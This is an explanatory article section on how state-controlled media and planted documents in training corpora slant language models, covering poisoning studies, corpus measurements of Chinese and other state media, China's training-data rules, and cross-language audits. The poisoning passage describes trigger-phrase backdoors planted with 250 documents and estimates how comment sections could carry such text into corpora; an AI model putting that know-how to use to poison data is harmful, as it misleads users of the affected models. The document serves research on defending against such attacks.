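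Credibility had only a small effect in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, probably because their documents all agreed, so there were no conflicting claims for a source's reputation to decide between. By contrast, Li and colleagues gave each side the same number of passages, and a modest preference has the most influence when the sides are balanced.

### Sources that are false on one subject

A source's reputation helps only if the learner can check some of the source's statements against other evidence. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the questions and answers provided that evidence. Without them, the model would have had no basis for treating the two strings differently.

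The learner must also assume that a source is about as accurate on the subject in question as on those it can check. Suppose a state newspaper is right about football and the weather 95% of the time but right about strikes only 10% of the time. A blog is right 70% of the time on every subject. They disagree about whether a strike took place, and true and false strike rumours are equally common. A reader who treats their errors as independent, and knows only the newspaper's record on football and the weather, would calculate the probability that it is right as

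$$\frac{0.95\times 0.3}{0.95\times 0.3+0.05\times 0.7}\approx 0.89.$$

With the newspaper's real accuracy on strikes, the answer is about 0.05. Its accurate football reports have made its false strike reports more convincing. A newspaper that was wrong about everything would do less damage, because the reader would soon learn to distrust it.

If a reader kept only one overall accuracy record for each source, that record would hide the false strike reports, as a pooled error rate does. If strikes were 2% of the newspaper's coverage, she would still give its strike reports an 86% chance of being right. To detect the false reports, she needs independent checks on some of the strikes.

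A language model could in principle learn that a newspaper is reliable on football and unreliable on strikes, but only if its corpus contained enough accurate text about strikes to show the difference. Joshi and colleagues' second corpus comes closest to testing this, and the model trained on it extended an author's errors to someone who had been truthful. Neither Li and colleagues nor Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a source whose accuracy depended on the subject.

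### How few planted documents can change a model

Some experiments have changed a model's behavior with far fewer documents than Slocum and colleagues needed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

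This result does not mean that 250 documents can make a model believe a falsehood. The trigger phrase had almost no other use in the corpus, so the planted documents were nearly all the evidence about what should follow it, however much other text the model read. With a false date for a bridge, every document that gives the true date is evidence against it. A trigger also affects only prompts that contain it, while a false belief can affect any prompt about the subject. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

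In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted false beliefs, such as that California is larger than Texas, without using a trigger. The planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens, which is more than 200 times the size of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Even after post-training, the models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, and that still worked at 0.001%. They therefore did not find the minimum amount needed to plant a false belief.

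*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller amounts, using preferences between companies, such as Citroën over Renault. When planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens (about 520,000, close to the amount in the trigger experiment), a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5% for the clean model. But the clean model had almost no preference to overcome, and the experiment didn't test false answers to factual questions. Later training on ordinary conversations reduced the increase from 11 percentage points to about 2. Smaller models kept more of the effect when the planted share was 0.1%.

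An outsider could plant such text in website comments. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. After allowing for text extraction and filtering, they estimated that about 0.13% of attempts across all pages would reach a training corpus. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which automated software could manage. They also tested having a language model rewrite the pages before training, which removed the gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the planted claims.

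## State-controlled text in training corpora

Researchers wrote the false documents in these experiments. Governments can produce consistent text on a far larger scale because they can tell newspapers what to print, delete what other people publish, and make writers afraid to publish.

In China, central government bodies such as the Communist Party's Publicity Department send scripted articles to newspapers, and both party and commercial papers print them. The state also selects existing articles from official sources for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that Alibaba developed, reportedly with the Publicity Department. Each of these selected articles may be accurate, but they probably leave out the same things because the selection is centrally controlled.

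| Method of control | Effect on a corpus | Kind of error | What would help a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts sent to newspapers | Many copies of one account | Copied errors that depend on the subject | Knowing which documents share a script |
| Curated apps | Approved accounts become more common | Selection, with shared omissions | Text from outside the approved sources |
| Deletion | Unwelcome reports disappear | Data missing not at random | Copies saved before removal |
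| Self-censorship | People never write some reports | Missing data that leave no record | Text by people whom the state cannot punish |

This classification is an inference from how each method works. Researchers have measured how much state-controlled text is in training corpora, but not how the errors in that text are distributed.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), the earliest of these measurements, compared Baidu Baike with the Chinese-language Wikipedia, both of which developers use as training data. Baidu Baike's staff review every edit before it appears, and editors must register their real names. For pages on subjects such as national leaders and the military, editors may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page about the student leader Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

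China has blocked the Chinese Wikipedia since 2015. An earlier block, in 2005, also reduced contributions from people outside the mainland, who had lost part of their audience. Baidu Baike had 16 million entries by 2019, about 16 times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive to developers who wanted more text.

Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on each encyclopedia. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. For a word $t$, such as "election", they calculated

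$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A}\cos(t,p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B}\cos(t,q),$$

where $A$ is a set of positive words, $B$ is a set of negative words and $\cos$ measures how similar two lists are. A higher score means that the encyclopedia uses the word in more favourable company.

The table shows how many standard deviations the average score in Baidu Baike was above or below the score in Wikipedia. One test used words that match official propaganda themes, treating stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative. The other used a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

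| Subject | Propaganda themes | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the larger differences are in the direction censorship would produce, and embeddings trained on the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, differed from those trained on Wikipedia in similar ways. The last row is inconsistent. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike contained too little about dissidents to give their names a clear association. Although Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more pages than Baidu Baike linking to two thirds of the 18 people they checked. Deletion can therefore leave a model with a weak association for a person's name instead of a negative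 one.

They then used the embeddings to train programs that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. All the programs trained on the same labelled headlines, so only the embeddings differed. Overall accuracy was almost identical. The best type of program labelled 82.8% of test headlines correctly with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's.

But the mistakes differed by subject. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, all three types of program rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. One program labelled a headline about the Taiwanese president's hope for democracy in Hong Kong as negative, while human readers labelled it positive. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have chosen Baidu Baike and missed the political difference.

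These results don't isolate the effect of censorship, since the two encyclopedias also have different writers and readers. Yang and Roberts regard the Chinese Wikipedia as the closest available substitute for an uncensored Baidu Baike, but China's block on Wikipedia has weakened it too. The results also concern attitudes, which may have no true answer to recover.

### Matching web pages to scripted news

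Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much state-coordinated media had spread into an open training corpus. They define state-coordinated media as news that the state has scripted or curated. Their corpus was the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use.

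They compared it with about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to government scripts, and with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo.

Their method divides each document into overlapping sequences of five words and counts how often each sequence occurs. If $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the counts of sequence $g$ in two documents, the cosine similarity of the documents is

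$$\frac{\sum_g a_g b_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g b_g^2}}.$$

The similarity is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they are identical. Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents with 500 distinct sequences each would match if they shared at least 100. If the web page had 2,000 sequences instead, it would need to share at least 200 of the script's 500. The threshold is well below 1 because web pages often include menus, advertisements and other articles.

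Two research assistants checked the threshold by reading pairs of documents and judging whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. One assistant found copying in 85.6% of pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, and the other found it in 94.8%. Both found it more often at higher similarities. So some matches are probably false, but most reflect real copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned soccer or the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

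An overall rate of 1.64% is large for a single type of text. Waight and colleagues ran the same test with about 746,000 Chinese Wikipedia articles, roughly as many as the state-coordinated articles, and only 0.13% of CulturaX matched. The 1.64% figure also probably understates state influence, because it covers only two of the ways the Chinese government shapes the news. Match rates were higher when they used articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main television news.

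### Copies on unrelated websites

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, though this was higher than the 7.64% for all the Chinese documents. The ten websites with the most matches included those of Xinhua, the State Council, a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. Together, they supplied only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches, though part of the corpus had no usable web addresses.

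Blocking official websites would accomplish little, because removing every known government and news site would lower the match rate in the remaining text only from 1.64% to about 1.56%. Removing duplicates is not enough either, because these matches remain in CulturaX even after its creators removed duplicates.

Waight and colleagues think that some matches come from newspapers that had to carry a script, but that more come from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet. Most matching documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article. For example, a county government and a university might both promise to "enhance the four consciousnesses", a Party slogan, in announcements about unrelated events.

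The distinction matters when a learner counts sources. If many documents copy a false claim from one script, counting them as one source can turn the claim from the majority view into a minority one, as in the bridge example.

But if the documents share only a slogan, their writers may have learned the answer independently, and treating them as one source would discard good evidence. A developer would have to check whether the shared passage contains the claim in question. The developer can't tell this from the match rate, which is also an average over many questions. Scripts might supply almost every document about one meeting and none about another.

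### State media in 114 languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media by web address instead of wording. They used State Media Monitor, a database that sorts outlets into seven levels by funding, ownership and editorial control. They combined three levels into a "controlled" group and four into an "independent" group, which includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. To find each outlet's web address, the researchers used a language model to suggest it and then checked it by hand.

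They extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training corpora that also draw on Common Crawl. This produced 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. The total includes articles that reappear in later crawls, because developers train on these repeats too. Without repeated addresses, the total is 58 million.

The table shows the share of each language's pages that came from state media, and how much of that text came from controlled outlets. Some outlets have no label, so the remaining text is not always from independent outlets.

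| Language | Pages from state media | Controlled share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The shares are largest in languages with little other text. FineWeb-2 has 166,000 pages in Uyghur, compared with 636 million in Chinese, so about 30,000 state media pages make up 17.8% of the Uyghur total. At least 10% of the Uyghur pages came from controlled outlets. These outlets may not all be Chinese, because the database also classes the US agency that runs Radio Free Asia as controlled. A high share, such as Norwegian Nynorsk's, is not necessarily a sign of propaganda.

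The Chinese figure of 0.2% is about an eighth of what Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two studies used different corpora and lists of outlets, so the comparison is rough. But most of the matching text in CulturaX was on websites that a list of official addresses would miss, which probably explains much of the gap. If state text spreads the same way in other languages, the figures in the table are too low.

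State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of these state-media pages in 2013, about 60% from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93% by mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last rise mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from independent publishers fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

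The effect on proportions is the same as if a censor had deleted the independent pages. The ratio of controlled to independent pages rose from about 1.5 before the change to about 13 afterwards. These figures use each outlet's 2025 label for every year, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

### Russian and Ukrainian accounts of Crimea

In some disputes, a corpus contains scripts from both sides. Li and colleagues compared controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets. They used language models to extract individual factual statements from about 269,000 articles and group them by topic. In English, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. On the 2014 referendum, Russian outlets reported that about 97% of voters supported joining Russia, and Ukrainian outlets described a vote held under military pressure.

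Most of these statements do not directly contradict each other. For example, a report can give the official result correctly without mentioning the soldiers. The two sides also focused on different subjects. Russian outlets supplied 96% of the Russian- and Ukrainian-language statements about the bridge from Russia to Crimea, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. Whether Crimea belongs to Russia is a disputable fact in the sense used earlier, since one side stresses physical control and the other international law.

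Where the accounts do conflict, a learner has two groups of sources, and those within a group probably share the same errors. The number of documents on each side depends mostly on how much each government publishes. The comparison included 215,984 English articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, a ratio of 53 to 1. A majority vote among these articles would favour Russia on almost every disputed point. In a real English corpus, private newspapers and other text would outweigh both sides, but a language such as Belarusian may have much less of this other text.

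Opposing accounts at least show a learner which claims are disputed and so need checking, but a single government's text on its own domestic affairs may not.

### China's rules on training data

Since November 2025, China has also had national standards for the training data of companies that offer generative AI to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires a provider to sample each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not use that source. The provider must sample the data again after collection and filter all of it before training.

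The prohibited information covers 29 types of risk. An earlier draft of a companion standard treated criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering content about China as safety problems, according to *Safety Specifications*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

If the final rules cover the same material, they remove criticism of the Party from training data whether or not it is true. If 60 of a news site's 1,000 articles (6%) criticise the Party, the provider must reject the whole site, including accurate reports on medicine and football. If only 40 do, the provider may use the site but must filter out those 40.

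The companion standard, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), sets out how to check the result. Inspectors examine at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be free of prohibited content. They also test at least 10% of the data automatically, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. A corpus can therefore pass while still containing a small amount of prohibited text.

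Some of the requirements resemble remedies for false data but don't ensure that the data are true. The companion standard requires providers to assess whether their data are truthful, but it doesn't define a test of truth for pretraining data. Inspectors check only whether the provider made an assessment. Providers must also use several sources for each type of data, such as text in one language, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. These sources may not be independent, because newspapers that print the same script can count as separate sources. The 1% minimum also limits each type of data to 100 sources, which favours large suppliers over small websites.

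A provider that uses foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so much of the uncensored writing in Chinese counts as foreign. Neither standard gives a figure for the proportion.

Providers must record the web address or supplier of each item, which could help researchers trace copied text if they had access to the records. It is unclear how strictly regulators apply these rules. CSET's translators doubt that the government can enforce the more demanding ones while Chinese companies are competing intensely.

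In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate people, according to gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The rules would require developers to train on datasets that conform to "core socialist values", so political content would become a reason to include a dataset as well as a reason to remove text.

### Unknown error rates

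None of these studies measured how much state-controlled text is false. Waight and colleagues matched wording, and Li and colleagues matched web addresses and explicitly made no judgement about accuracy. Some of this text is probably true, such as a script that announces the date of a Party congress. Researchers could estimate the share of matching documents with false claims to within about five percentage points by checking a random sample of 400, but they would need evidence from outside the government's control, which is hardest to find on the subjects it controls most tightly.

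The amount of selective text is also unknown, because measuring it requires estimating what people would have written without censorship. The encyclopedia comparison gives only a rough estimate of this, and only for one kind of writing.

Shared wording is an imperfect guide to whether errors are independent. Text matching misses rewritten scripts, and it misses reporters who obey the same ban without reading each other's work, even though their errors would agree. The share of documents with related errors could therefore be higher than the match rate, or lower if many documents match only because they repeat the same slogans.

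Researchers could test directly whether two newspapers' errors are independent by using questions whose answers are already known. If each newspaper is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on the same question about 4% of the time. If that figure is close to 20%, the second newspaper adds almost no information. Researchers would have to run this test separately for each subject.

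## Effects of state-controlled text on model answers

After searching CulturaX, Waight and colleagues ran five more studies, numbered 2 to 6, to test whether state-controlled text in a corpus changes a model's answers. Studies 3 to 6 measured favourability, or how positively an answer reflects on a government, its leaders or its institutions. An answer's favourability does not determine whether it is true, so these results mainly concern slant.

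### Memorised phrases

Because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, Waight and colleagues tested in study 2 whether the companies' models could complete passages of state-coordinated media from memory. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of that media and the 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and asked it to continue. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than about 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

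Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases. Waight and colleagues estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, which makes it less likely that the models guessed the endings of formulaic phrases they hadn't read.

The researchers chose the phrases that models were most likely to have memorised, so the percentages do not show how much state text the models were trained on. A model that completes a slogan also may not agree with it in its other answers.

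Waight and colleagues later repeated the test on ten newer models for a companion website. Its *Memorization Evidence* page reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Changes to the test may explain part of the increase. The newer models received an instruction to continue the text without comment and could write 256 tokens instead of 64. The new scoring also accepted a match anywhere in the output, so a longer answer had more chances to match.

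### More pretraining on scripted news

Study 3 is the only one of the five in which the researchers controlled a model's training data. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained scripted newspaper articles, the second contained unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, length and year, and the third contained ordinary web pages that shared little wording with state-coordinated media.

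The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, trained each copy to follow instructions in English, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy with no extra pretraining. If the documents had no effect, the answers would be judged more favourable in about 50% of comparisons. After 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80%.

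The other two sets also made the model more favourable, but by less. The table summarises answers to one question after 64,000 training examples.

| Extra pretraining | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
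| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

Chinese text may be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control, such as patriotism. The result for ordinary web pages supports this objection to the studies that follow, but it does not separate patriotism from state influence, because censorship and self-censorship also shape web pages that share no wording with a script. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the clearest evidence that scripting has an effect, though it may partly reflect subject matter, because the researchers matched articles only by broad topics, such as business or local politics.

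Favourability and accuracy can diverge, as they did on another question. When the researchers asked whether China's local elections were fair, all four copies answered that they were, at least to some extent. The copy trained on scripted news praised the government's supervision of the vote. The copy trained on unscripted news added that candidates need government approval. The copy trained on ordinary web pages gave the most misleading detail, describing a "multi-party system" when China's other legal parties accept the Communist Party's leadership. One question is too few to rank the training sets by accuracy.

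The effect spread to questions about China in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker in Korean. Waight and colleagues attribute this pattern to shared tokens, since Japanese uses many of the same characters as Chinese. English answers also became somewhat more favourable, while answers about other countries changed much less.

The researchers found similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was smaller when the instruction training was in Chinese, so later training can weaken what a model learns from state text. They also note that documents used late in training tend to have more influence, and they trained their model on the state text after all its other pretraining data. The earlier data included little Chinese text that might have contradicted the scripts. The experiment therefore shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but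 not how large the effect is in a commercial model.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from Chinese state text, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In study 4, Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question. All the assistants were fluent in Chinese and had either studied Chinese politics or grown up in China.

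On 70 questions about China, raters chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, such as the United States and Germany, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from guessing. This makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is more positive about everything in Chinese.

The language of a question can also change answers about many subjects other than China, even though the average for those questions was near 50%. The assistants often agreed that the Chinese answer was more favourable on some of these questions and less favourable on others, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. Only the answers about China moved consistently in one direction.

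The researchers then used language models to judge answers to 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the share of comparisons in which the answer in Chinese was judged more favourable rose from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. Answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in several models, while those about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

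A language model used as a judge might have the same slant it is meant to detect. To check this, Waight and colleagues had three people label a sample of the pairs and used a statistical method to correct the model's judgements. The correction barely changed the estimates. This is good evidence that the judge's errors did not produce the result, though the human and model judgements could still reflect the same assumptions about what counts as favourable.

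Real users don't often ask whether a country is an autocracy, so study 5 used 822 questions from records of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

In a sample of 98 Chinese-language conversations about Chinese politics from the chatbot records, 46 users wanted the model to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. When users ask the model to write something, a slanted answer may end up in a new text under a person's name rather than the model's.

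### Media freedom in 37 countries

Patriotic writing could explain the Chinese result, but then a similar result should appear in other languages. Study 6 compared 37 countries, not including Russia, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Danish text about Denmark, for example, comes mostly from Denmark. The researchers asked about 134 questions on each country, in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

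For countries with a less free press, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, models gave more favourable answers in the country's own language than in the comparison language. For the countries with the freest press, including Denmark, Norway and Sweden, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the local language were less so. Patriotism alone would not produce this difference unless people in less free countries also wrote more patriotically.

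The result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the rest in wealth, in history and in how much text their people put online. Waight and colleagues could not change a country's press laws and retrain the models, but they tested several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English text is unusually hostile to less free countries | Compare with Spanish or Chinese instead of English | Same pattern, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when compared with Chinese |
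| Some languages are more positive about every government | Ask about the United States and China | Generally no similar pattern, though languages of less free countries were somewhat kinder to China |
| The press freedom index is a poor measure | Use five other measures of censorship and media control | Similar results, but weaker for a government's technical capacity to censor |
| The judging model is biased | Have GPT-4o judge the Claude answers too | Very similar results |

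The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially in the Claude models. The researchers suggest that these models tended to avoid judging politicians. If so, a small difference between languages may result from a model avoiding such judgments rather than from a lack of slanted text in its training data.

None of these tests separates the effect of the media from the other effects of authoritarian government. State control is still a better explanation for the slant than home-country sentiment alone, because study 3 shows that scripted text can cause the slant and study 6 shows that it appears where governments control the press.

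### Newer models

The main audits used models from 2023 and 2024. For the companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison of Chinese and English on nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, all nine were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Companies have since released stronger models.

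The size of the gap is hard to compare with the earlier results because the method changed. A panel of six models judged the new answers, and the researchers dropped any question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the original study, a refusal usually lost to a real answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, dropping those questions removes the cases where state influence might matter most.

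DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons. The figure was low because its English answers already described China's political system in official terms, such as "whole-process people's democracy", which left little room for the Chinese answers to be more favourable.

To compare different models, the researchers gave each combination of model and language a strength $s$, such that

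$$P(a \text{ is judged more favourable than } b) = \frac{s_a}{s_a+s_b}.$$

*Cross-Model Audit* describes this method. *Model Audit* reports that, in both languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer, so it would do so in about 98% of comparisons with an average model. A small gap between a model's answers in two languages can therefore mean that both have the same slant. The comparison does not show whether DeepSeek's slant came from its corpus or from later training by its developer.

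Waight and colleagues also repeated the comparison of 37 countries. *Cross-National Audit* reports that less press freedom was still associated with more favourable answers in the local language. Refusal rates again varied widely, from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the models did not all answer the same questions.

### Two scripts for one language

Chinese and English differ in much more than politics, and a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided this problem by comparing simplified and traditional Chinese characters, because they could ask a question in both scripts with the same words and grammar. Most people in mainland China write in simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones.

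The researchers used open requests such as "Tell me about Taiwan". When they asked ChatGPT in simplified and traditional Chinese about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, both answers described the Uyghurs' language and religion. The simplified Chinese answer ended by mentioning some recent tension with Han people, while the traditional Chinese answer described mass surveillance, detention camps and international condemnation. The simplified Chinese answer left out the government's treatment of the Uyghurs but contained no obvious falsehood about it, as one would expect from a corpus in which censors had deleted reports of that treatment.

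The researchers trained a classifier to detect text resembling writing that had passed through censorship, and it was 91% accurate in tests. They also measured refusal, sentiment and word associations. Lantern, which publishes summaries of censorship research, reports that all seven models showed a significant bias on at least one measure. In general, answers in simplified characters were more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text.

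The scripts also differ in ways unrelated to censorship. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) tested whether models used the right regional word for things. Most were more accurate in simplified Chinese, and in traditional Chinese they often gave the mainland word. The paper suggests that Taiwanese terms are rare in training data. So a model may answer differently in traditional characters partly because it has less text to draw on. A shortage of text explains differences in vocabulary better than it explains why only one answer mentions detention camps.

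The comparison may also understate state influence. In Waight and colleagues' pretraining experiment, scripted news in simplified characters had its largest spillover on questions in traditional characters. If the same happens in commercial models, their answers in traditional characters are partly slanted too.

Ahmed and colleagues also asked questions in English and requested answers in Chinese. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, according to Lantern. The language of the question and the language of the answer both seem to affect the bias.

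### Models that retrieve state media

A chatbot can also read state media when it searches for documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Li and colleagues, who compiled the collection of state media from 136 countries, tested this with four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, each asking which claimant a territory belongs to.

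In one arrangement, the model read only state media from the country whose language the question was in, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In another, it read state media pooled from every claimant. The researchers also compared articles in English, which governments aim mostly at foreigners, with articles in local languages.

Answers differed most between languages when the model read one country's English-language articles. Li and colleagues compared how much the answers agreed with Wikipedia when the question was in the language of the country that controls the territory and when it was in another claimant's language. The relative difference exceeded 100% for two of the models. The English articles may have been more slanted, or the models may have been more easily influenced by English text, but they could not tell how much each contributed.

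Pooling the claimants' articles made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy. Across 16 combinations of model and state-media source, agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight, rose in two and stayed about the same in six. When the models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in seven of eight cases.

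That last comparison favours Wikipedia, because Wikipedia also supplied the reference answers. Li and colleagues call agreement with those answers "factuality", but ownership of a disputed territory may have no single true answer. The experiment shows more clearly that reading both sides was not enough for models to recover the reference answer. Two governments' claims can be opposite and equally self-interested, and neither article indicates which claim an independent source would support.

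### Audits of factual accuracy

Urman and Makhortykh tested models on false claims by comparing their answers to questions about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Google's chatbot followed Russian restrictions more closely when the question was in Russian, and it was prone to giving false information about opponents of Vladimir Putin. This tests truthfulness more directly than a favourability score does, but a company's safeguards could have caused some of the differences.

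In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open models without those safeguards. They selected ten Russian wartime narratives, such as the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and the denial of atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. The models had to divide 100% of the probability between each narrative and an opposing position. The researchers chose positions they could compare with the scholarly consensus.

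The four models were Google's Gemma 3 12B, two versions of it adapted for Ukrainian, and one version, called Saiga, adapted for Russian. Saiga rejected Russian claims most strongly, while a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted them least when the questions were in Russian, so the nationality of the adaptation did not determine the answers.

Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the content of the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompt mattered more than the community a model was meant to serve. This is compatible with the work of Waight and colleagues, who studied the effect of particular text, not the intentions behind a model. It also shows that language alone is a poor guide to the errors a model has learned, because a Russian-language training set could contain state news, independent journalism or neither.

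An earlier audit of three commercial chatbots, which Kamińska and Klynina also discuss, found that the same question about Russian disinformation could get an accurate answer in one session and a false one in another. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help a user only if the accurate answer came up most often.

Audits of Chinese developers' models have also scored accuracy, but their results combine the effects of the training corpus with those of deliberate censorship. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five such models on ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found both refusals and inaccurate answers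 in responses to a set of 145 political questions. Refusal rates differed less between Chinese and English prompts than between Chinese and foreign developers' models.

These audits show that models sometimes repeat state falsehoods, but not how often the differences in favourability between languages involve a false statement. To find out, researchers would have to split the paired answers into separate factual claims and check each against evidence the government does not control.

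### Why one language does not correct another

When a model answers a question differently in Chinese and English, it has learned from at least two bodies of text with different slants or errors. Its training data therefore already included text that could challenge the Chinese answer. In principle, the model could compare the two accounts, but its differing answers show that it does not fully do so.

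The pretraining objective does little to make a model reconcile accounts that conflict across languages. For example, half of the documents about a strike might be in Chinese and half in English, with 90% of the Chinese ones and 20% of the English ones denying that it happened. A model that gave the same answer in both languages would do best by assigning denial a probability of 55%, for an average loss of about 0.69. Assigning it 90% in Chinese and 20% in English would lower the average loss to about 0.41. The model would therefore predict the text better by keeping the two accounts separate, even if it had been trained on every document in both languages.

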